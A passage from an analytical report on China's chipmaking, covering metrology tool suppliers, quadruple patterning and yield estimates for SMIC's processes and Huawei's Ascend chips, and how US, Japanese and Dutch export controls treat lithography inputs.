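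| Company | Country | Known for | Share of the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLA | US | Optical inspection, overlay, mask inspection | Over 49% (2025) |
| Applied Materials | US | Electron-beam tools | At most about 12% (implied, 2025–26) |
| ASML | Netherlands | Optical overlay, electron-beam inspection | No more than Applied Materials |
| Onto | US | Film and shape measurement, packaging inspection | No more than Applied Materials |
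| Hitachi High-Tech | Japan | CD-SEMs | Under 7.5% (implied, 2025) |
| Nova | Israel | Shape and material measurement | Under 7.5% (implied, 2025) |
| Camtek | Israel | Packaging inspection | Under 7.5% (implied, 2025) |

These shares include mask inspection, which puts Lasertec in the top five. They are also a poor guide to who leads in any one type of tool. A fab that needs a CD-SEM, for example, will consider Hitachi High-Tech well before KLA. In December 2022 Applied Materials claimed more than 50% of sales of electron-beam systems. The equipment analyst Robert Castellano objected that such claims are selectively framed, since KLA still dominated metrology and inspection as a whole. Both companies' leads can be real, because electron-beam tools are a small part of the market.

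Chipmakers have fewer overlay suppliers to choose from than the table suggests. Semiconductor Engineering names ASML, KLA and Applied Materials as suppliers of overlay and width measurement for advanced lithography. KLA and Applied Materials are American, and ASML makes the scanners.

### What Chinese toolmakers have shown

Chinese toolmakers often announce a delivery long before the customer formally accepts the tool. Acceptance is better evidence, though it doesn't show how many of a fab's critical layers depend on the tool. The table lists the most advanced chip generation documented for each type.

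| Tool | Company | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Film thickness | Jingce | Accepted at 7 nm |
| Optical shape measurement | Jingce | Accepted at 7 nm |
| Electron-beam defect review | Jingce | Accepted at 7 nm |
| CD-SEM | Jingce | Delivered at "1X nm" (somewhere from 10 to 19 nm) |
| CD-SEM and electron-beam inspection | Dongfang Jingyuan | In service at 28 nm |
| Bright-field inspection | Jingce | Accepted at 28 nm, delivered at 14 nm |
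| Inspection of unpatterned wafers | Jingce | Developed for 28 nm |
| Overlay | Skyverse | Third generation on sale, node not stated |

Jingce has the clearest record. More than 70% of its new chip-equipment orders in the first half of 2026 were for processes finer than 28 nm. Its strongest products measure averages over a target or re-examine defects that another tool has found. Its tools for finding unknown defects on a patterned wafer, which is harder, are a generation or two behind its best ones. It has now delivered bright-field tools for two 14 nm orders. It lists no overlay tool.

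Skyverse sells an overlay tool, and it names the third-generation version among the products that raised its sales by 49% in 2025, to 2.05 billion yuan. It has the widest range of tools among the Chinese companies, including several kinds of optical inspection tools and new electron-beam and X-ray tools. But its report summary does not name a chip generation on which any of these tools has been proven, or give the overlay tool's accuracy. As a rule of thumb, a measuring tool's own error should be no more than a tenth of the tolerance, or 0.2 nm for an overlay tolerance of 2 nm.

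Dongfang Jingyuan, the Beijing company that also sells mask-correction software, specialises in electron-beam tools. It had shipped 60 tools by 2025, according to the Chinese chip news site 爱集微, and expected its next generation to handle 14 nm. Its first CD-SEMs ran at a quarter of the speed of the leading foreign models, but the company says its latest ones are comparably fast. Zhitong Finance's *Dongfang Jingyuan Science and Technology Innovation Board's IPO has been inquired* (2026) reports batch orders from an unnamed "customer G". Another 爱集微 article, though favourable to the company, says Applied Materials and Hitachi have the advantage in precision, stability and efficiency.

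SiCarrier, the Shenzhen company with links to Huawei, is the hardest to assess. It showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, some of them for metrology, but no one can judge from a display how they perform in a fab. RSIC, in Shanghai, also makes optical tools for measuring film thickness and shape.

SMIC could probably do much of its film and shape measurement with Chinese tools. The tools for measuring overlay and inspecting patterned wafers look much harder to replace, and quadruple patterning relies heavily on both.

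### The 25% figure

Chinese suppliers reportedly had a 25% share of metrology spending in 2025. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) attributes this figure to the Taiwanese news outlet Anue, so it is less reliable than the 35% for all equipment, which comes from the industry association. Anue also reports that the metrology share has risen about 10 percentage points since 2022, and an increase, at least, is believable.

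The level is harder to reconcile with the companies' sales. In 2025 Skyverse had sales of 2.05 billion yuan and Jingce's chip-equipment business about 1.32 billion. Dongfang Jingyuan had about 317 million yuan (Zhitong's English text gives this in dollars, almost certainly a translation error, since it gives the losses in yuan). Together that is about 3.7 billion yuan, or $515 million. Skyverse quotes a Yole estimate of $4.45 billion for the Chinese market, and Jingce quotes one of $5.58 billion from the research firm QYResearch. The three companies therefore had 9% to 12% of the market.

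For a 25% share, other Chinese suppliers would have needed to sell more than these three combined. SiCarrier might account for some of the gap. Anue may also have measured share by orders or number of machines instead of sales revenue. Counting orders would make a large difference, because they run well ahead of sales. In August 2026 Jingce alone had 3.6 billion yuan of chip-equipment orders still to fill. Definitions of domestic share clearly vary for the equipment industry as a whole. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 23.2% in 2025, well below the association's 35%.

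Even if the 25% figure is correct, it doesn't show which tools the fabs bought. A film-thickness tool for a 55 nm line counts as much as an overlay tool of the same price for a 7 nm line. Yole Group says that high-end metrology and inspection in China still depend on foreign vendors, and KLA remains the largest supplier there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against using market shares to judge specific capabilities. Its data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for itself, so they could miss some of what Huawei's partners can do.

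The share will probably keep rising regardless of the tools' quality. Since the end of 2025, Chinese authorities have required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, according to TrendForce. A fab can meet that quota with etching, cleaning and film-measurement tools and still buy its overlay tools from KLA, as long as KLA can sell them.

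## Why can a factory with working tools still fail to make enough good chips?

Each tool in a fab works on a wafer that dozens of other machines have already altered. A deposition machine can lay down the exact film its recipe specifies and still spoil the layer if the lines underneath are 2 nm too wide. Engineers call making hundreds of such steps work together process integration. A fab also has to find out why its chips fail, and each attempt can take months. Large AI chips need a much cleaner process than phone chips do.

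### Four lines from one

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, is a good example. Its transistors have fins, thin upright walls of silicon that carry the current. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, sliced through a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and found fins at a pitch of about 32 nm. They concluded that SMIC most likely prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm and doubles them twice. The exposure itself is easy for an immersion scanner, with a k1 of 0.45. The hard part comes afterwards. With plausible widths, it goes like this:

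1. A chemical vapour deposition machine lays down two sacrificial films on top of a hard mask, a tough film that will later protect the silicon. The scanner and a plasma etcher shape the upper sacrificial film into lines 44 nm wide, called cores.
2. An atomic layer deposition machine coats the cores with a film 20 nm thick. It lets in one gas at a time and adds roughly 0.1 nm per cycle, so after about 200 cycles the film is equally thick on the tops, walls and floor.
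3. An etcher cuts straight down and clears the flat surfaces, leaving spacers on the walls of the cores. If it stops too early, film still covers the cores. If it runs too long, it wears down the spacers.
4. Another etch removes the cores without attacking the spacers, which now stand at a pitch of 64 nm. A cleaning machine washes off the residue. As the wafer dries, surface tension pulls neighbouring spacers together, so they must be stiff enough not to touch.
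5. The etcher copies the spacers into the lower sacrificial film, which gives a second set of cores. The fab repeats steps 2 to 4 with a film 12 nm thick and gets lines 12 nm wide with 20 nm gaps.
6. The scanner exposes one or more cut masks, and an etcher removes the lines that the circuit does not need. A row of transistors in N+3 is 228 nm tall, enough for seven fins at this pitch, but has only four. The cuts therefore take out about three lines in seven.
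7. The etcher copies the remaining lines into the silicon. The fab cleans the wafer, fills the gaps with silicon oxide, polishes the surface flat and etches back some of the oxide to expose the tops of the fins.

An early error changes the gaps that every later step has to work with:

| Error | Four neighbouring gaps (nm) |
|---|---|
| None | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Core 2 nm too wide | 20, 22, 20, 18 |
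| First spacer 1 nm too thick | 21, 20, 21, 18 |
| Second spacer 1 nm too thick | 20, 18, 20, 18 |
| All three | 21, 20, 21, 14 |

In the last row, no step is off by more than 2 nm, but one gap in four has lost 30% of its width. Plasma etches narrow gaps more slowly than wide ones, so the trenches between the fins will have different depths, and the oxide may leave holes in the narrowest. The cuts also get harder, because a cut that should end in the middle of a gap can miss by 10 nm before it touches a fin when the gap is 20 nm wide, but by only 7 nm when it is 14 nm wide. An engineer who finds damaged fins might blame the scanner when the cause is a spacer that is too thick.

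Fixing one step can cause problems in another. For example, taller fins carry more current but bend more easily during cleaning. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements imply that the exposed fins in N+3 are about 5 nm wide and 50 nm tall, slimmer than those in TSMC's N6 process.

Quadruple patterning depends on several kinds of machine besides the scanner. The market shares below are CSET's figures for worldwide sales in 2024.

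| Job | Tool | Main foreign makers | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacers | Atomic layer deposition | ASM International, Tokyo Electron | Under 1% |
| Cores and hard masks | Chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 7%, mainly Piotech and Naura |
| Shaping and transfer | Plasma (dry) etcher | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | 11%, Naura and AMEC |
| Removing leftover resist | Dry stripper | Kokusai, Lam Research, PSK | 35%, mostly through Mattson, a US-based company under Chinese ownership |
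| Washing and drying | Wet cleaner | Screen, Tokyo Electron | ACM Research is a growing supplier |
| Flattening | Polisher | Applied Materials, Ebara | Mainly Hwatsing; US makers have 60% |

China is weakest here in atomic layer deposition tools, which set the spacer thickness. SMIC most likely makes its finest spacers with imported machines.

Small losses at each step add up. If each of 500 steps left 99.9% of chips unharmed, only 61% would survive all of them. If each step left 99.99% unharmed, 95% would survive.

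### How defects turn into yield

Suppose fatal defects land at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then gets A × D of them on average, and the chance that it gets none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch may put twenty defects on one chip, but the chip can fail only once, so clustering leaves more of the other chips intact. A common formula allows for this:

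Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

The number α is smaller when the clustering is stronger. The table uses 2, a typical value.

| Chip | Defects per cm² | Yield, random defects | Yield, clustered defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 0.5 | 61% | 64% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 51% |
| AI chip, 8 cm² | 0.5 | 2% | 11% |

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 65 chips of 8 cm². If defects fall randomly, a fab with 0.1 defects per cm² would get 29 good chips from the wafer, and a fab with 0.5 would get one. The second fab could still do decent business making smaller chips, such as those for phones.

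Neither formula covers systematic faults, such as a pattern that the process cannot print reliably anywhere. These faults can cause most of the failures in a new process, and they can ruin chips of any size.

### Spare cores and smaller dies

An AI chip consists largely of identical processor cores, so its designer can include a few extra and switch off the bad ones. Nvidia's H100, for example, has 144 processor blocks, but the main version uses 132.

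Suppose our 8 cm² chip has 64 cores that take up 80% of its area, and the designer needs only 60. The chip works if the remaining 1.6 cm² has no defects and the cores have no more than four defects in total. At 0.1 defects per cm², the four spare cores raise the yield from 45% to 85%. At 0.5 defects per cm², they raise it from 2% to 35%. Spare cores can't compensate for a defect in the circuits that connect the cores or control the chip.

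A company can also sell damaged chips as slower models, but only if customers want them. CSIS, in a passage that SemiWiki reproduces, says that Huawei's customers, unlike Nvidia's, have little interest in degraded AI chips.

The designer can also divide the chip into smaller dies (separate pieces of silicon) and connect them in one package. At 0.5 defects per cm², 14% of 4 cm² dies work, compared with 2% of 8 cm² ones. The fab has to test the dies before pairing them, because pairing untested dies would bring the yield back to 2%. Assembly also ruins some chips. CSIS's industry sources said about 75% of Huawei's two-die Ascend 910C chips survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

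Huawei has made its dies smaller. The research institute Epoch AI reports that the 910C used two dies of about 665 mm², while its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch thinks yield is the likely reason, since many of the older dies came from TSMC and the new ones depend much more on SMIC. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in December 2025 that Huawei's roadmap showed its next chip performing worse than its current best, which could mean SMIC was struggling.

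### How a fab learns from its failures

It is hard to tell why a processor failed, because the fault could lie in any of dozens of layers. Fabs therefore build simple test structures on the same wafers. A long, winding wire shows whether lines break, and two interlocking combs show whether neighbouring lines touch. A chain of a million vertical contacts shows whether any of them fail. If one contact in ten million fails, about one chain in ten will not work. At that rate, a chip with five billion contacts would have about 500 bad ones.

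Fabs measure test structures with electrical probes partway through the process and again at the end. They also make test chips full of memory, because each memory cell has an address that engineers can use to locate the fault when the cell fails. In failure analysis, engineers cut a thin slice out of that spot with an ion beam and examine it under an electron microscope.

Engineers then test a fix, for example by giving half the wafers in a lot a longer spacer etch and leaving everything else unchanged. Small improvements are hard to detect because yield also varies by chance. On a wafer with 80 large dies and a yield of about 20%, that variation is 4 or 5 percentage points. Engineers would need about seven wafers in each group to detect a 5-point improvement and about 160 to detect a 1-point improvement. A high-volume fab can run the larger test within its normal production, but a small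 fab cannot spare the wafers.

The main limit is the time each experiment takes. As a rule of thumb, a wafer needs about a day per mask, so a process with 76 masks takes around 11 weeks. With two more weeks for testing and analysis, a fab can run only about four full experiments in a row each year. If each experiment cut the defect density by a fifth, getting from 0.5 to 0.1 defects per cm² would take seven experiments, or nearly two years. Each mask that multipatterning adds makes the experiments longer.

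Fabs can speed this up by moving urgent wafers to the front of every queue, running many experiments in parallel, or processing only the few layers in question, which takes days or weeks. But engineers can't learn from a partial run how a new spacer affects a contact made 40 steps later. Changes that involve the finished package take even longer. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished AI chip.

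### Knowledge that recipes leave out

A recipe lists gases, temperatures and times, but it leaves out much of what experienced engineers know. Two chambers of the same model can etch at slightly different rates, and either may behave differently just after cleaning. An engineer who has seen the same ring of bad chips before may trace it to a worn part in an hour, while a newcomer could need several experiments.

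Toolmakers' engineers carry some of this knowledge from fab to fab. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron taught parts of the process to CXMT, which also hired engineers from its Korean and American rivals. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei recruits people from TSMC, ASML, Applied Materials and KLA. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, held senior research posts at TSMC and Samsung. People like him can help a company avoid many approaches that don't work, but much of what they know applies to their old employer's tools and materials.

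Chinese fabs also pass knowledge to domestic toolmakers. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their foreign machines so that local suppliers can tune their own. Progress is uneven, and one equipment executive heard from a customer that an SMEE scanner still did not work properly after a year in the fab.

Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong's advanced chipmaking arm because the Chinese government told it to. Hua Hong plans to make several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. If Hua Hong gets good yields within a few months, SMIC's knowledge is easier to pass on than most accounts of chipmaking suggest.

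### Intel and Samsung

Intel could buy any tool it wanted when it developed its 10 nm process. It planned to start production in 2016 but did not reach high volume until 2019. Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of its previous process and tried to reach it by using quadruple patterning, a new metal (cobalt) in the finest wires, and gate contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, all at once. In 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed the low yields largely on multipatterning. EUV was not ready for production when Intel designed the process, so Intel used DUV scanners. TSMC used the same kind of scanners to start volume production of its 7 nm chips in 2018, but it had chosen a less demanding minimum metal pitch of 40 nm, compared with Intel's 36 nm.

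Intel eventually got the process to work and sold it in large volumes, later under the name Intel 7. So the design was workable, but it took a very experienced company about three extra years.

Samsung already had EUV scanners when it announced the first 3 nm production in June 2022, about six months before TSMC. It had also switched to a new kind of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel, while TSMC kept the older fin design for one more generation. In 2024 the Korean press reported a yield of around 20% for Samsung's second 3 nm process. Samsung has not published a figure, but there is stronger evidence of trouble in its own Galaxy S25 phones, which used Qualcomm processors made by TSMC in every market in early 2025 instead of Samsung's planned 3 nm chip.

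Samsung had trouble before that, too. SemiAnalysis compared identical small processor cores in two phone chips, one made on SMIC's N+2 process and the other on Samsung's nominally more advanced 4 nm-class process. The cores performed about equally well, which SemiAnalysis attributed partly to good yield at SMIC and poor yield at Samsung.

### What SMIC's chips reveal

SMIC was shipping chips from its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by mid-2022. N+2 followed in Huawei's phones in 2023 and N+3 in late 2025. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as a version of SMIC's 7 nm technology with smaller features, still well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung, though some reports call it a 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner's figures support TechInsights' description, with N+3 about 5% denser than TSMC's N6 and about 18% less dense than its N5.

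SMIC needed more patterning steps than TSMC to reach that density. The finest wires in N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, which requires quadruple patterning, while TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning at about 40 nm. Ahmad and Wagner found that the N+3 wires vary in width between 21.5 and 24 nm, the kind of variation that small spacer errors produce. The trenches that hold these wires also narrow more towards the bottom than those in the layers above, which leaves less room for copper.

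Like Intel's 10 nm process, N+3 uses quadruple patterning without EUV, places contacts directly above the gate, and fits three of the wires in the next layer up into the space of two gates. N+3's finest wires are even closer together than Intel's were. SMIC had the advantage of knowing that Intel had made such a process work, but Intel's experience suggests that N+3 probably had low yields at first.

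The Kirin 9030 also lags in speed and power use. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of the gap comes from Huawei's designs, and the comparison is with chips made on newer processes. Some of the Kirin's cores could not hold their rated top speed, which might be due to limits on heat, power or stability.

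A teardown can't measure yield, because it only examines chips that passed testing. The Kirin 9030 would look the same under the microscope whether SMIC had thrown away a tenth as many chips as it sold or ten times as many.

### The yield estimates

Public estimates of SMIC's yields are all second-hand, and several come from a single person:

- CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from March 2025, has a figure from one unnamed source, who said that about 16 of the 80 Ascend 910B dies on a wafer worked fully.
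- The Financial Times had a higher figure for the 910C a month earlier, also from industry sources, who said the production line had just become profitable. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, relayed it.
- Two bank estimates agree with each other. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* took one from a snippet on social media, and Saleem, in *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units Of Its Ascend 910 Series*, reported the other, from Mizuho.
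- Bloomberg's estimate for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, appears in Tom's Hardware.
- For SMIC's "5 nm" process, the low figure is in AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which also puts the cost 40–50% above TSMC's. The high figure comes from an anonymous tipster and appears in Sohail, in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*, which notes that others disagree.

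Yields for chips of different sizes are not comparable, so the last column shows them as defects per cm², calculated with the simple formula. The Ascend figures are based on an assumed die area of 6.66 cm².

| Chip | Reported yield | Source | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 20% | CSIS | 0.24 |
| Ascend 910 series | About 30% | Morgan Stanley, Mizuho | 0.18 |
| Ascend 910C | Nearly 40% | Financial Times | 0.14 |
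| Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Bloomberg | Die size not given |
| "5 nm", chip not stated | As low as 20% | AEI | 1.15 for a 1.4 cm² phone chip |
| "5 nm", chip not stated | 60–70% | Tipster | 0.25–0.36 for a 1.4 cm² phone chip |

The estimates are more consistent than they seem. A process with 0.25 defects per cm² would yield about 19% on the large Ascend die and 70% on a phone chip, so CSIS's source and the tipster could both be roughly right. AEI's 20% also fits if it refers to a large AI chip, but if it refers to a phone chip, the process would have to be very poor. TSMC has reported about 0.1 defects per cm² for its 7 nm process.

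SMIC's 7 nm process therefore probably had between 0.14 and 0.25 defects per cm² in early 2025. These estimates also include chips that failed for other reasons, such as running too slowly. The Financial Times figure is especially uncertain because the 910C has two dies, and "yield" might refer to the finished package rather than the individual dies.

The evidence for N+3 is thinner. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch, according to Tom's Hardware. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) went further, saying N+3 would not be viable for large AI chips. But Epoch AI reports that Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3 and had one version in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. The smaller die probably helped. If N+3 had 0.24 defects per cm², a 4 cm² die would yield 38%, and a wafer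 would give about 54 good dies instead of 16 with the larger die.

### What Huawei's output implies

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. These figures are weak evidence of SMIC's output, because Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The two years of shipments would require about 2 million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter failed in packaging. TSMC could have supplied all of them, though SMIC did make some.

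The 2026 figures are more informative, because Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. It shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year, according to IDC figures in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million for the full year, including about 1.07 million of the new 950s. If 80% survive packaging, Huawei needs about 2.7 million good dies for those:

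| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 7,800 |
| 40% | 57 | 3,900 |
| 60% | 86 | 2,600 |

Estimates of SMIC's capacity are much larger than any of these. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Nikkei's sources gave a far lower figure of under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, for all of China's 7 and 5 nm output, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Even at the lower figure, SMIC could make enough AI chips for Huawei at a yield of 20%. Huawei's output therefore shows that N+3 can produce working 4 cm² dies, but not that its yield is high.

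Epoch AI sees high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's production, but Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, name SMIC's capacity as the immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips. Both could be right. Making thirty million phone processors a year would take Huawei another 8,000 wafers a month at a 70% yield. With a 20% yield on AI dies, Huawei's total use would be almost 16,000 wafers a month, which would leave little for other designers if Nikkei's figure is correct. Better yields would free up wafers without new scanners.

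SMIC's profits don't settle the question either. Its gross margin rose to 25.3% in the second quarter of 2026, but co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the growth came mostly from AI-related chips other than processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

### Progress on imported tools

SMIC has improved its process three times under US sanctions, which some people take as a sign that the controls failed. After Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro in 2023, CSIS wrote that the gap between China's best chipmaking and the rest of the world's had shrunk despite the restrictions. SMIC's N+3 process supports part of this argument, because its transistor cells take up about 18% less area than those of N+2. SMIC made them smaller without EUV, largely through better integration and more compact layouts.

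But SMIC did it mostly with foreign machines. N+3 uses equipment from before 2022 plus some domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's designs by getting as much as possible out of its foreign equipment. So N+3 is good evidence that skilled engineers can get more out of tools they already have, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same on a production line of Chinese-made tools.

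It is also hard to know how far SMIC would have got without export controls, though it would at least have had less quadruple patterning to master. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC would probably have bought many EUV machines after the first one in 2019, and could have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. As it is, SMIC's N+3 process has half the transistor density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

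Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's N5, but it would need quadruple patterning for at least one more metal layer, and probably two. They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect making them together to take longer and leave less room for error than the step from N+2 to N+3.

SMIC also has to learn to use domestic tools. Nikkei Asia reports that these tools have already caused significant yield losses at SMIC and CXMT, though both companies are continuing their trials. Each time SMIC replaces an imported machine on a critical layer, its engineers have to repeat some earlier experiments, and they can run only about four full experiments a year, one after another.

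## Which inputs are under export control, and which are only concentrated?

Export rules cover nearly all the inputs made specially for EUV, along with advanced mask writers and the best measuring tools. They are much less strict on ArF photoresist and DUV mask blanks, which SMIC's current process uses constantly. Japanese companies dominate both markets and can generally sell either product to a Chinese fab without a licence unless they suspect a military use.

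### Four kinds of restriction

A government can restrict an export because of what the item is. The US lists such goods, software and know-how in its Commerce Control List, which appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Each entry has a code such as 3B001. The 3 stands for electronics, and the letter gives the type of item: B for manufacturing and test equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for know-how. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a licence. Exports to China require one if the entry lists "national security" as a reason, but not if the only reason is "anti-terrorism", which applies to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

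Other rules depend on the buyer. The US Entity List has included Huawei since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. An American supplier needs a licence to sell goods to SMIC, even if they are not on the Commerce Control List.

End-use rules depend on what the buyer will do with the item. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to supply any item under US jurisdiction if they know it will help make chips at a Chinese fab that produces advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" means roughly the 14 or 16 nm generation and finer. A related rule covers items for Chinese toolmakers, and US citizens need permission to support advanced fabs in person.

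The US also claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology. These foreign-product rules matter because many of the suppliers are Japanese or Dutch.

Two companies can face different export rules for equivalent products. A US resist maker needs a licence to ship ArF resist to SMIC because SMIC is on the Entity List, but a Japanese company shipping an equivalent resist from Japan does not need one.

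Japan and the Netherlands control exports mainly by listing items. Both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on a common list and enforce it through their own laws. China is not a member. The group works by consensus and includes Russia, so the other members have made most new chip controls outside it since the invasion of Ukraine. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, added several controls that it described as consistent with those of its partners.

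### What the resist entry leaves out

US entry 3C002 requires a licence to ship these resists to China:

- positive resists optimised for wavelengths from 15 nm up to, but not including, 193 nm
- resists optimised for wavelengths between 1 and 15 nm, which includes EUV
- electron-beam and ion-beam resists with a sensitivity of 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre or better
- resists optimised for surface imaging, in which exposure changes only the top of the film
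- resists for imprint machines that can make features of 45 nm or less

ArF light has a wavelength of 193 nm, so ArF resist falls just outside the entry. It belongs in 3C992, which covers positive resists for wavelengths between 193 and 370 nm, including KrF and i-line resist. That entry has only an anti-terrorism control. Entry 3E001 covers the technology for making EUV resist but expressly excludes the technology for 3C992 resists.

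Read literally, the electron-beam entry covers only very fast resists and leaves out the slow ones that mask shops use for their finest work. Its threshold is a sensitivity of 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre or better, which means the resist needs a dose of 1 microcoulomb per square centimetre (µC/cm²) or less. The mask-writing examples earlier used 75 µC/cm². At 1 µC/cm², a pixel 10 nm on a side would receive about six electrons, give or take 2.5, which is far too noisy for fine patterns. Some of the slow resists might count as EUV resists instead, but only if the maker optimised them for EUV.

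Since 2022 the US has required a licence to export anything on the Commerce Control List to Russia, including 3C992. An American company can ship ArF resist without a licence to an unlisted Chinese maker of 40 nm chips, but not to any customer in Russia. The US could therefore use existing law to control ordinary resist for China as a whole, but has chosen not to.

### Blanks, masks and templates

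Entry 3B001 covers EUV blanks, defined by their molybdenum and silicon mirror, and exporting them to China requires a licence. DUV blanks fall under 3B991, an anti-terrorism entry for coated plates more than 125 mm on a side.

Finished masks face tighter rules than the blanks they are made from. Entry 3B001 covers masks for any chip that is itself on the national security list. It also covers phase-shifting masks for light with a wavelength below 245 nm, which includes ArF but not KrF, at 248 nm. Masks for uncontrolled memory chips are exempt. EUV masks need a licence for every destination, although BIS makes an exception for countries with equivalent controls.

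A Chinese chip designer could therefore find it harder to import a finished ArF mask than the blank it was made from. This hardly affects SMIC, which has its own mask shop and needs only the blanks, but it hurts designers and smaller fabs that would otherwise order advanced masks from Japan or the US.

Imprint templates come under 3B001 if they are for listed chips. But a template starts as the same kind of quartz blank as a DUV mask, so a company with a good enough mask writer could import the blanks and make its own templates.

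### Mask tools, pellicles and tracks

That company would struggle to buy the mask writer. Entry 3B001 covers focused-beam mask writers that have either a spot smaller than 65 nm and a placement error below 17 nm, or an error below 23 nm between two layers on the same mask. NuFlare's MBM-1000 has beamlets 10 nm wide, and good multi-beam machines place features to within 1 or 2 nm, so every writer for advanced masks easily meets these criteria. The criteria come from the Wassenaar list, so they also apply to NuFlare in Japan and IMS in Austria.

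The entry includes specially designed parts, and 3D002 covers the software that runs the machines. If a Chinese mask shop already owns a foreign mask writer, its supplier may therefore need licences for repairs and software updates.

The export controls on mask inspection tools depend on the type of mask. Entry 3B002 covers inspection tools designed for EUV blanks or patterned EUV masks. Inspection tools for ordinary DUV masks fall under 3B991, as do mask repair machines.

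The rules for pellicles and tracks also differ between EUV and DUV. Entry 3B001 covers EUV pellicles, the machines that make them, and any equipment designed for coating, baking or developing EUV resist. It also lists equipment for "depositing" the resist, which covers dry-resist machines such as Lam Research's. No entry names DUV pellicles or tracks.

Japan's rule of July 2023 added 23 types of equipment to its export control list, including EUV tracks, EUV pellicles and EUV mask inspection tools. The US entries on these inputs closely match Japan's. The Dutch rule of September 2023 covers advanced immersion scanners, EUV pellicles and the machines that make those pellicles. Neither the Japanese nor the Dutch rule added ArF resist or DUV blanks.

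### Correction software and the keys that unlock it

Software for correcting EUV masks has its own entry, 3D003, which requires a licence for China. Until December 2024, no comparable entry covered DUV.

That month BIS added a group of software entries, including 3D993, which covers computational lithography for DUV masks and chip-design software for multipatterning. The entry has no minimum chip generation, so as worded it includes programs for 130 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones. Whether a sale needs a licence depends mainly on the customer, because the entry refers exporters to the rules for particular companies and for Chinese toolmakers. American companies wrote most of the commercial programs, including Calibre, which Siemens acquired when it bought the Oregon company Mentor Graphics. The US therefore has more direct control over this software than over resist or blanks.

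Other new entries cover software that improves a scanner. Entry 3D993 includes any software that raises the output of a controlled scanner by more than 1%. For a scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour, an upgrade that adds four wafers an hour would qualify.

The same rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also covers software keys, the codes that let a customer use a program or machine. BIS now gives a key the same classification as the software it unlocks, or the matching software classification if it unlocks hardware. This includes keys that renew an existing licence. If SMIC's licence for a correction program expires, its supplier needs the same US approval to send a renewal key as to sell the program again.

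### Measuring and inspection tools

The December 2024 rule also created two equipment entries, 3B993 and 3B994, that cover the tools most useful for DUV multipatterning. As with the DUV software, whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on the customer.

| Tool | What the entry covers |
|---|---|
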